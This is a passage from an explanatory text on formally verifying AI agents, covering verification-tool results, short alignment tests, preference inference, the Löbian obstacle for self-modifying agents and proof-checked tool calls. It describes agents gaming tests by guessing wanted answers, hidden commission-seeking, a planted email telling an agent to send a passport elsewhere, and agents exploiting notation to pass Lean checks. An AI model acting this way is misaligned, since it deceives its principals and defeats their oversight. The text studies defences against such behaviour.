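The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines bounds with splitting, much as in the ticket example, but its bounds are tighter and it runs on graphics processors.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The 138-million-parameter classifier appeared in only 18 problems, some of which involved changing a single pixel. By contrast, Konstantin Kaulen trained six much smaller image classifiers to make their labels provable, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. The tool failed to finish 2,994 of them. One of the classifiers labelled 84% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but the tool could prove only 66% both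 correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For another classifier and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The runner-up, which Anthropic's Claude models largely wrote over two months, had no recorded errors. But the organisers often don't know the right answer in advance, so a false "proof" can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers want to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

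Rounding is also a problem, because many tools use exact arithmetic while the networks calculate with rounded numbers. If a score is very close to zero, the installed agent may buy a different ticket from the one in the proof.

### Why these methods don't settle what a language model will do

Language models are far larger than most of these networks, which makes them harder to verify. A verifier also needs a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For an image classifier, the property to prove can be that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255. The requirement that an agent act as its principal prefers doesn't specify the region or the condition.

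The proof would have to cover every email that means a meeting is provisional, such as "Let's pencil in Tuesday", and nobody knows how to describe all of these emails as a range of numbers. Trying every possible message is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages of 1,000 fragments.

The competition's sentence classifier is a small example of the problem. In one of its two tasks, it has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. They draw a box around the points for a question and its paraphrases, and a verifier tries to prove that the classifier labels everything in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover phrasings of the question that fall outside the box.

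The outputs are no easier to specify. An agent may search a website, read the results, write a message and buy a ticket, and each step changes the input to the next. A specification that ranks the agent's actions would need to cover every page the website might return. *ZonoGPT* (Hai Duong and colleagues, 2026) works towards verifying large GPT-style language models, but better bounds on a model's outputs would not show which outputs the principal prefers.

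Training an agent against an automatic checker does not replace a proof either. Yu (2026) warns in *No Free Checker*, a survey of checkers for robots, that a checker's judgments may match people's on ordinary behaviour but fail on the behaviour that training produces, because training pushes the robot towards behaviour the checker misjudges. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) points out that even a checker that applies its rules perfectly can establish only whether behaviour follows those rules, not whether it matches what their author intended.

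### When a short test is a proof

Under strong assumptions, a few questions can prove that a trained agent is aligned in situations that nobody has tested. Brown and colleagues compare their test to a driving test, except that passing it guarantees good choices everywhere in a given environment. In symbols, their condition for alignment to within ε is that, for every state s:

> V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

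Here V*(s) is the highest expected total reward from s under the human's reward function R, and V^π(s) is the expected total under R if the agent follows its policy π. Later rewards count for less in both totals.

For exact alignment, the agent's reward function R′ has to belong to what Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward set:

> {R′ : every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R}

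This normally excludes the all-zero reward function, which makes any behaviour rational.

To turn the condition into a test, Brown and colleagues assume that a state's reward is a weighted sum of its features. In their island example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The human's weights are 50 for the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water.

Let w′ be the agent's weights. For a state s and an action a, let Φ(s, a) be the feature totals to expect if the agent takes a and then follows a policy that is optimal for the human. The test checks this inequality for every state s, every action a that is optimal for the human there, and every action b that isn't:

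> w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

The inequalities mean that no single departure from the human's policy would give a better result, as measured by the agent's own weights. A standard theorem extends this to any series of departures.

A simpler island shows how this works. Suppose the agent has only three routes to the goal, and ignore the discount on later rewards:

| Route | Land squares | Water squares | Human's total reward |
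|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| Long path | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Shortcut through water | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Let the agent's weights be g for the goal, l for land and w for water. It prefers the direct path to the long one if 3l > 5l, so l must be negative. It prefers the direct path to the shortcut if 3l > l + w, so w must be less than 2l. g cancels out because all three routes end at the goal.

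An agent with weights of 10, −2 and −5 passes, although none of its weights match the human's. An agent with weights of 50, −1 and −1.5 matches the human on two of the three weights but fails because it would take the shortcut, which it scores at 47.5, over the alternative, which it scores at 47.

The full island gives many more inequalities, but most follow from a few others. Brown and colleagues find that two questions are enough. In each, the agent chooses between two paths. One question tests whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the other tests whether it prefers land to water. Any agent that meets their assumptions and answers both correctly will act optimally from every square.

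The tester could also ask for the agent's weights directly, or ask how much reward it assigns to particular states. If there are k features, k well-chosen states are enough to calculate the weights.

The proof has a gap when two actions are equally good for the principal. Suppose the principal values a direct train at 2 and two slower trains from a junction, A and B, at 1 each. The agent values the direct train at 2, A at 5 and B at 1. The test compares the direct train with going to the junction and then following a policy that is optimal for the principal. If that policy takes B, the agent passes because it values the direct train more than B. But after the principal delegates to it, the agent will go to the junction and take A.

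Checking the inequalities for every policy that is optimal for the human would close the gap. The gap doesn't arise if the tied actions lead to the same feature totals, as with two equally long paths over land.

### Two questions for infinitely many environments

A principal may want one test that covers many environments. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries are enough for such a test if the tester can build any environment and the agent is rational. The method resembles the question that determined the utility of a €150 ticket.

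The tester rescales the human's rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In both test environments, an agent in any other state can either stay there forever or take a gamble that moves it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise.

Suppose the human's reward for some state is 0.6. In one environment, the tester sets α slightly below 0.6 for that state, and the agent should stay. In the other, α is slightly above 0.6, and the agent should gamble. If the agent does both, its own rescaled reward for the state must also be close to 0.6.

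The gap on each side of 0.6 is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the gap is 0.01, so the values of α are 0.59 and 0.61. An error of 0.01 at every step adds up to at most 0.1. The agent might overrate its own policy by 0.1 and underrate the best policy by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2.

An agent that passes is aligned to within ε in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions and their effects differ. However, each query requires the agent's entire policy. With a million states, the tester has to examine almost two million choices. The proof also has to exclude an agent that is indifferent between all states, since it could pass by luck.

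### What happened when Brown and colleagues tried the tests

On small grids, no misaligned agent passed the tests that queried its weights or its preferences between paths. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues gave the test generator no reward function. It had to learn what a simulated human valued from the human's choices between pairs of drives, and it kept only the most useful of these questions for the test.

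The best tests classified every sampled reward function correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 questions that the generator had asked the simulated human. But this perfect score was measured on a sample, not proved like the two-question result for the island. Tests of this kind rely on an estimate of what the human values.

In a pilot study with human preferences, which Brown and colleagues supplied themselves, the best accuracy was 72%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since they aimed for roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned reward functions. They judged whether a reward function was aligned by looking at a drive it produced. They call this procedure "unjustified" because a reward function can produce a reasonable drive and still go wrong in situations that the drive never reaches. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how well such tests would work for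 ordinary users.

### What the short test takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if the agent is rational, meaning that it always maximises its expected total reward. Its answers then show what it will do elsewhere. Without this assumption, an agent that ranks tickets correctly but has a faulty purchasing routine could answer every question correctly and still buy the wrong ticket. Language models give different answers when the same question is reworded, so it would be unsafe to assume that one reward function explains everything they do.

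The agent and the human must also use the same features. Suppose a ticket-buying agent earns commission from one rail company, but the tester's list of features contains only price, travel time and flexibility. If no question involves that company, the agent can pass the test and then book the company's trains whenever possible. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, that a neural network can learn them, and that robots can sometimes detect that a feature is missing and ask about it. They also suggest that an approximate match may be enough for a useful test, but such a test would not be a proof.

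Finally, the answers must be truthful. An agent that recognises the island test needs to know only two correct answers to pass it, and Brown and colleagues want to use a single test for every agent. A longer test wouldn't help much if the agent can work out which answers the tester wants. Reading the reward weights from the agent's code would avoid the problem, but a language model has no labelled list of weights for price and travel time.

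Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who relies on an agent's actions rather than its answers, and knows nothing else about the agent, cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observations. The agent may choose at random, and an agent that occasionally chooses wrongly always has some chance of making no mistakes during the test, however long it runs.

Eight tests were enough for the ticket buyer only because its rule was known to always give the same result in the same situation. A finite check is also enough if there are finitely many states and the tester can see the probability of each action in each one.

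### Behaviour doesn't reveal what someone wants

Even if we knew for certain what someone would do in every situation, we couldn't infer their preferences from that alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

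Suppose a principal always books the €40 fixed ticket, even though meetings move so often that flexible tickets would be cheaper overall. Each of these explanations fits every booking:

| What the principal wants | How the principal chooses | What an agent should buy |
|---|---|---|
| To pay as little as possible on the day of booking | Rationally | Fixed ticket |
| To pay as little as possible overall | Underestimates how often meetings move | Flexible ticket |
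| Nothing in particular | Always does the same thing out of habit | Any ticket |
| To pay as much as possible overall | Makes the same mistake, and also pursues the opposite of what they want | Fixed ticket |

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The habit explanation contains little else, so it is close to the simplest possible. A sensible explanation is longer because it must also separate the person's wants from their biases.

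The last explanation is about as simple as the second, since it only reverses what the principal wants and how the principal pursues it. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. This argument depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no settled definition.

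An agent that guesses its principal's preferences wrong could do a great deal of damage. For any policy it adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) at least half the maximum possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learning system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Brown and colleagues' test assumes that the agent is rational, which serves the same purpose. This assumption fixes the planner, so the agent's answers reveal its rewards.

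A proof about choices doesn't need the agent's preferences, as the first ticket buyer showed, but it does need the principal's. Answering a question is also behaviour, so asking the principal helps only if someone assumes that the answers are honest and well considered. A record of past bookings can supply the ranking for a proof only after someone decides which bookings were mistakes.

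## Can an agent prove that its successor will choose well?

Agents can delegate too. A ticket-buying agent might hand a booking to another program or replace itself with a new version that covers more rail companies. If it acts only on proof, it must first prove that its successor will choose well.

It is hard to prove that a successor will choose well, even when its program is short and takes few inputs. An agent can't, in general, prove that its own reasoning leads only to true conclusions, so it can't prove this about a successor that reasons in the same way.

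### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent of this kind and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. A Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003), starts with a program for its task and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings and the utility function it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof of this statement, called the target theorem:

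> Making this rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The machine doesn't automatically adopt the first rewrite that offers a small gain, because the value of continuing to search includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is "globally optimal" in this sense if the axioms are consistent. The machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, not calculate them. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time the change takes.

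The axioms must also be true, not just consistent. The axiom "meetings never move" is consistent but false, and a ticket buyer that relied on it could prove that it should delete its code for flexible tickets.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. He doesn't consider this a serious drawback, since people couldn't do much with such improvements either. He also points out that a proof of the target theorem covers all the later rewrites that the current one leads to. But this makes the theorem harder to prove, because if the new version will also act on proofs, the old version has to show that those proofs will lead to good actions.

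### Why the parent can't trust the child's proofs

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a problem with such proofs and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, describes "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

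*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version of the design. An agent has a safe default action and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. This component may suggest a different action but must supply a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid.

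For a ticket buyer, the default might be to ask the principal. Let T be the formal theory in which the agent proves things, and let G(a) mean "action a is at least as good for the principal as asking". The ticket buyer (the parent) is considering whether to hand its next booking to a new version (the child) that follows the same rule in the same theory. It reasons as follows:

1. According to the child's code, the child will either ask or take some action a for which it has found a proof of G(a) in T.
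2. If the child asks, the result is as good as asking.
3. If the child takes another action a, then T proves G(a).
4. Therefore G(a) is true, and the child's action is at least as good as asking.

The problem is the last step, where the parent has to infer, inside T, "G(a)" from "T proves G(a)".

Suppose one possible action is to buy ten first-class tickets. The parent can easily prove that this is worse than asking, but it also has to prove that the child will never find a proof of the opposite. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that buying the tickets is better than asking. So the parent would have to prove that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

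Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, extends this to every statement. Write □φ for "T proves φ" and T ⊢ φ for the claim that T does prove it. For any consistent theory T that has a computable list of axioms and includes enough arithmetic:

> If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The parent can therefore trust the child's proof that an action is good only if T already proves the action is good.

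The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **Necessitation:** if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **Axiom K:** T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- **Axiom 4:** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The steps are:

1. T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
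2. T ⊢ □ψ → □φ. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, and by axiom 4 so is □ψ. Axiom K combines these to make φ provable.
3. T ⊢ □ψ → φ, from step 2 and the assumption that T ⊢ □φ → φ.
4. T ⊢ ψ, because step 3 is what ψ states.
5. T ⊢ □ψ, by necessitation.
6. T ⊢ φ, from steps 3 and 5.

The same argument applies to logics that describe what agents know, where □φ means "the agent knows φ" and □φ → φ is an axiom because nobody can know something false. If such a logic also allows self-referential sentences like ψ, Löb's theorem makes every sentence provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way, and proposes two weaker ones that don't.

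### Why not just predict the child or assume that it is right?

The parent could avoid the obstacle by predicting exactly what the child will do. If it knew that the child would buy the flexible ticket, it could prove directly that this is a good choice. But a parent that can predict every choice gains little from a cleverer child. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and searching effectively for ways to do so.

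Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is abstract reasoning about an agent whose exact actions the reasoner can't predict. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, introduces a paper on the subject by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They wanted an AI to reason reliably about its future versions, even if those versions are far more intelligent.

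Another idea is to add the missing step as an axiom, so that the parent can assume that whatever the child proves is true. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem makes that theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also show informally how such trust goes wrong. Their agent wants someone to press a button, but doesn't care when. Each day, it can press the button or wait, and it reasons: "If I wait, then tomorrow I will either press the button or have a good argument that it will still get pressed later. Either way it will get pressed, so I can wait." It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button.

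This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids it because it can't prove that its future self will act well, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. A good solution therefore has to let agents trust their successors without letting them put things off forever. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes the difficulty as a choice between strong fixes that lead to inconsistency and weaker ones that can lead to endless delay.

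### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The simplest solution is to give the child a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory, T₁, T₂, and so on, add the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. A parent that reasons in T₇ can then prove that a child that reasons in T₆ will choose well. But the seventh successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor of the same kind. Proving that all these theories are consistent also requires an assumption beyond ZFC, that a certain very large infinite set exists.

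Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising result, in which an infinite sequence of theories proves only true statements and each theory can prove that the next is reliable for certain statements. The theories are numbered upward rather than downward, so the agent never runs out of successors. However, a parent can trust its child's proofs only for statements of the form "at every time t, this condition holds", where a computer can check the condition for any given t. The condition could be "the agent never spends more than €200 in its first t bookings", for example, but "the agent will eventually buy a ticket" cannot be put in this form.

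This covers more than safety limits. Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts half as much as the previous day's. Rewards after the first ten days can then add at most 1/512 to the total. Fallenstein and Soares use such bounds to turn "this action is at least as good as the default over the whole future" into a claim about every finite period, which has the right form. The method requires that rewards be computable and that later rewards count for less, so it doesn't help an agent that doesn't care when someone presses the button.

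In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, a construction called parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number whose value it never specifies. Roughly, each agent proves that things will go well for κ more steps, and trusts its child for κ − 1. A reader of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* worried that the chain would stop once some agent discovered that κ had run out. The reply was that no agent discovers anything about κ, so it can always approve another successor. But each agent's guarantee covers only an unspecified finite number of steps. According to the paper's announcement, these methods only partly address the underlying puzzles.

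Limiting what the child may do also works. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding the child to act, so that it only helps the parent prove theorems. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The ticket buyer could freely replace the component that suggests tickets, but not the one that checks proofs. The parent would then never have to accept a conclusion without seeing its proof, but it would have to check every purchase itself and could never improve its checker.

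Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AI designs can avoid the logical problems of infinite sets by using only finite ones, which are enough for a finite universe. But a parent that could try every case in a finite system could also predict the child's choices, so this doesn't help with a child that is too complex to predict. Hibbard also discusses how hard it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems, and proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead.

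In some settings, Löb's theorem helps agents rely on each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's code. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, a short enough proof that both copies cooperate would make them both cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that such a proof exists, provided that the copies may search for long enough proofs, so both cooperate.

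This doesn't help the ticket buyer, because the statement "this ticket is at least as good as asking" isn't self-fulfilling. A proof of it would lead the child to buy the ticket, but wouldn't make the ticket any better.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

People trust their own reasoning without proving that it is sound. An agent could likewise be 99% confident that its future conclusions will be true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change how it will decide later.

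Suppose the ticket buyer can rewrite on Monday the rule that it will use on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to do so under these assumptions:

- Its results depend on what it does, not on how it decides.
- A rewrite changes its response to only one situation and can't force further rewrites.
- Its best choice on Tuesday is also part of the best combination of choices for the two days.
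- It knows on Monday that it will choose whatever has the highest expected utility on Tuesday, though not what that will be.
- It values this unknown choice at least as highly as it would value the best choice if it knew which one that was.

The proof compares rewriting Tuesday's rule with leaving it unchanged. Rewriting it to "buy the flexible ticket" can't be worth more than the best combination of choices for the two days. The other assumptions imply that the agent already expects to do that well without a rewrite.

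The third assumption rules out failures of coordination. In one of their examples, an agent presses either a red button or a green one, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red, even though pressing green twice would be better, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

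Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their paper, relaxes the assumption by allowing some error in the agent's estimate of how good its choice will be. If the agent undervalues its unknown choice by up to €2, a rewrite can look at most €2 better than it should, because the error doesn't grow through the proof. But the obstacle disappears only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for all possible rewrites together.

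Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches" and say that such theorems are far from giving significant practical advice. The theorem also uses only the agent's own utility function. A ticket buyer that values fixed tickets most, whatever the calendar shows, would therefore see no more reason to rewrite itself than one that shares its principal's preferences, and it would keep its bad ranking.

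To make the agent more realistic, Demski and colleagues use logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities as it computes. It is designed so that nobody with a simple betting strategy can keep making money from its errors. In the long run, a logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that it will later be confident of a statement, it becomes confident now.

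This kind of trust avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it is not a proof. The guarantees apply in the long run, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. These matter for the agents in *Understanding Trust*, which follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning about its situation, so it relies on its earliest beliefs. Demski and Martín Soto built a version of this theory on logical induction, but it was "not a very good one" and didn't lead to a theorem about self-trust. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would be enough.

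### Does the obstacle matter for real agents?

Today's agents don't choose by searching for proofs. A language model that books tickets has no theory T, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly limit what it can do. Many successors that a parent might want to verify don't search for proofs either. If the child follows the three rules of the repaired ticket buyer, for example, the parent can check all eight states without having to ask whether provable statements are true.

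A principal who delegates to an agent that does search for proofs can also avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory, one that assumes everything T proves is true, to prove that the agent chooses well. This assumption adds little, because anyone who relies on a proof in T already trusts T. The principal can't prove that the stronger theory is sound without a still stronger one, but one delegation requires only one such step.

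The obstacle is more serious for a long chain of successors that nobody outside the chain checks. Small risks add up over many successors, so an agent that wants to keep its principal's preferences intact throughout needs very high confidence in each successor.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that extensive testing and an intuition that a system will keep working are not enough when the stakes are this high. They want a formal understanding of why the system should behave well. They don't expect future AI systems to reason about the physical world in pure logic, but they think a self-improving AI would probably use some form of logic to become very confident about its successor's code.

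They also expect similar problems to arise without formal proofs. A system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed uses probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, yet it falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way. Replacing proofs with probabilities therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem, though this doesn't show that trained agents will run into it. When Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had MIRI's work reviewed, one reviewer took MIRI to believe that obstructions to proof would also obstruct practical reasoners. MIRI replied that this didn't quite capture its view.

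Some critics have proposed simply requiring a proof of safety for every modification. *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* replies that MIRI's work starts from this proposal. An agent that follows the rule in the simplest way can't approve even a successor that works exactly as it does. The critics would have a good case if the only drawback were that the agent had to reject some safe changes it couldn't prove safe.

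The problem can also arise when an agent relies on its own past work. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, describes an agent that runs out of memory and keeps its conclusions in a notebook. If it later reads "I proved in T that the flexible ticket is better", it can infer that T proves this, but not that the flexible ticket is better. It could record the whole proof and recheck it, but that would take more space and time.

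The wider subject is usually called embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that traditional models of rational action separate the agent from its surroundings, so the agent never has to reason about itself. A real agent is a physical system whose parts can change, and its models have to fit inside the world they describe. On this view, the obstacle is worth studying even if no agent ever searches for proofs in ZFC, because it reveals a gap in our understanding of how one reasoner can justifiably trust another that is at least as capable.

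Developers may not need a full solution. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, agrees that the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. But the reader would prefer work on systems that keep a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes, while the rest becomes very powerful. This might make it easier to show that the AI will have the properties its developers want. For a ticket buyer, the fixed part could be the proof checker and the principal's ranking. Any change to either would need approval from someone outside the chain, who could reason in a stronger theory but might take weeks.

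## Can each action be made to carry its own proof?

A fixed proof checker can also govern an agent that nobody has verified. The principal can demand a proof for each action and block any action that lacks one, instead of proving in advance that the agent will always act well. The agent could then be a language model with unknown aims, or one following an attacker's instructions, because the proof concerns what the action can do, not why the agent chose it.

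### Finding a proof and checking one

The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. As Ciliberto and colleagues describe it, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient sets the safety policy, which determines what the supplier has to prove, and doesn't need to know who found the proof or how.

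This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 attempts, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. A formal proof spells out every step, so a checker only has to compare each step with the rules of logic. The party that wants to act has to find the proof, which may take a long search.

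Ciliberto and colleagues apply this division of labour to an agent's tool calls, which are requests to other programs and services, for example to book a hotel.

### A contract for a family trip

Their main example is the family's travel contract. The travel agency's agent has to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa, and three clauses must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
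- It books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- It sends the passport only to the designated consulate.

The goal is confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The family puts €300 in escrow, separate from the travel budget, and the agency receives it once the agent proves it has reached the goal. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

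A program called the Airlock holds the escrow and the passport, runs the agent in a sandbox and carries out the agent's tool calls. Before signing, both parties can verify which software the Airlock is running. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and both parties agree to treat its ratings as correct.

Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a dishonest agent under this contract. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the recorded verdict. It then turns to the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books the first night for €900.

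Later, the agent downloads an email that tells it to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent can't prove that this address is allowed, so it can't send the passport. It also tries to collect the €300 while the visa is pending, and fails. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the same request succeeds without the family's approval. The Airlock works without detecting the commission or the attack.

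### What the agent has to prove

Each tool comes with a model of its possible effects. Write D(i, s, s′) if a call with input i, starting in state s, might pass through state s′. The state holds the contract's records, such as the total committed and the hotel ratings. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, and let v be what the agent can see of the state. The Airlock then works out what the agent has to prove, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation:

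> For every state s in which the contract is active, C(s) holds and the agent would see v:
>
> (a) D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
>
> (b) C(s′) holds for every s′ such that D(i, s, s′).

Part (a) excludes calls that the model doesn't cover. Without it, such a call would pass part (b) automatically, because there would be no s′ to check.

For a hotel booking, the model allows two answers. The hotel may refuse, which changes nothing, or it may accept, which adds the booking and at most its stated price to the records. The agent therefore has to prove that the clauses would still hold if the hotel accepted:

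| Requested booking | Total committed if accepted | Recorded rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belvedere, €260, before rating | €260 | none | rejected |
| Belvedere, €260, after rating | €260 | 5 | rejected |
| Aurora, €900 | €900 | 8 | accepted |

The proof for the Aurora needs only the facts that 900 is at most 2,000 and 8 is at least 7. A sound checker will reject any attempted proof for the Belvedere, because the statement to be proved is false.

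The obligation also covers what the agent can't see. If the contract hid the spending total from the agent, any proof would have to cover the case in which the agent had already committed the full €2,000, so the agent could never prove that a payment was safe.

It matters that the Airlock writes the statement itself, because an agent that can redefine the symbols in the statement can supply a valid proof of something trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited changes of notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs.

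A fixed rule, such as a cap of €600 per night, could also keep the agent within budget. But that cap would reject a trip with one night at €900 and two at €500, which the obligation allows because the total is only €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, for given tool models and a given view, any safe rule for approving calls is at least as strict as the obligation.

The world may change while the agent looks for a proof, so a control routine runs between calls. It can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. In another of their examples, an agent rents computers by the minute. If the bill is b, the computers cost r a minute and shutting them down takes h minutes, the clause for a budget B is:

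> b + rh ≤ B

With a bill of €80, a rate of €1 a minute, a ten-minute shutdown and a budget of €100, the control routine can wait ten more minutes. Then it has to start the shutdown, because the last €10 is reserved for shutting down. The agent can't spend that reserve, since any call that did would break the clause.

### Why the clauses hold for any agent

The main theorem is about the contract's records:

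> Once the contract starts, its clauses hold at every moment until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it supplies.

It has four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- The tool models include every state that a call can really reach, including through changes that the call didn't cause.
- The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and keeps them satisfied between calls.
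- The Airlock runs as designed, and in particular carries out exactly the call that the proof covers.

The proof goes through the operations in order. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. If one operation begins in such a state, the next does too, because each operation is either a control routine, which is assumed to preserve the clauses, or a call by the agent, which an accepted proof shows will preserve them.

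To protect the family's actual money and passport, the contract also needs fidelity (the records must describe the world correctly) and adequacy (the clauses must secure what the family wants). The agent must also be unable to act except through the Airlock. If it had the family's card number, it could book the Belvedere on an ordinary website, and the Airlock would have no record of it. When the agent is properly isolated, none of the assumptions depends on what kind of agent it is, so the family can replace it without a new safety argument.

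Isolating an agent is hard because a language model often runs on its developer's servers, which receive everything the agent sees. The travel contract therefore hides the passport's contents from the agent.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. After two nights at €900 each, only €200 is left. If no hotel rated 7 or more is available for €200 or less, every clause still holds but the agent can't reach the goal. The family will get its €300 back at the deadline, but may still owe €1,800 for the two nights.

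Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their proofs in Lean, but they leave a practical evaluation to future work. They don't report how often agents find the proofs they need in time, or how much computation the search takes.

### Checking the whole plan first

An agent is less likely to reach a dead end if it has to justify its whole plan before acting. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system that requires this. A language model writes a plan as a set of stages connected by tool calls, with conditions that determine which branch to take. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that:

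- every call meets the requirements of its tool;
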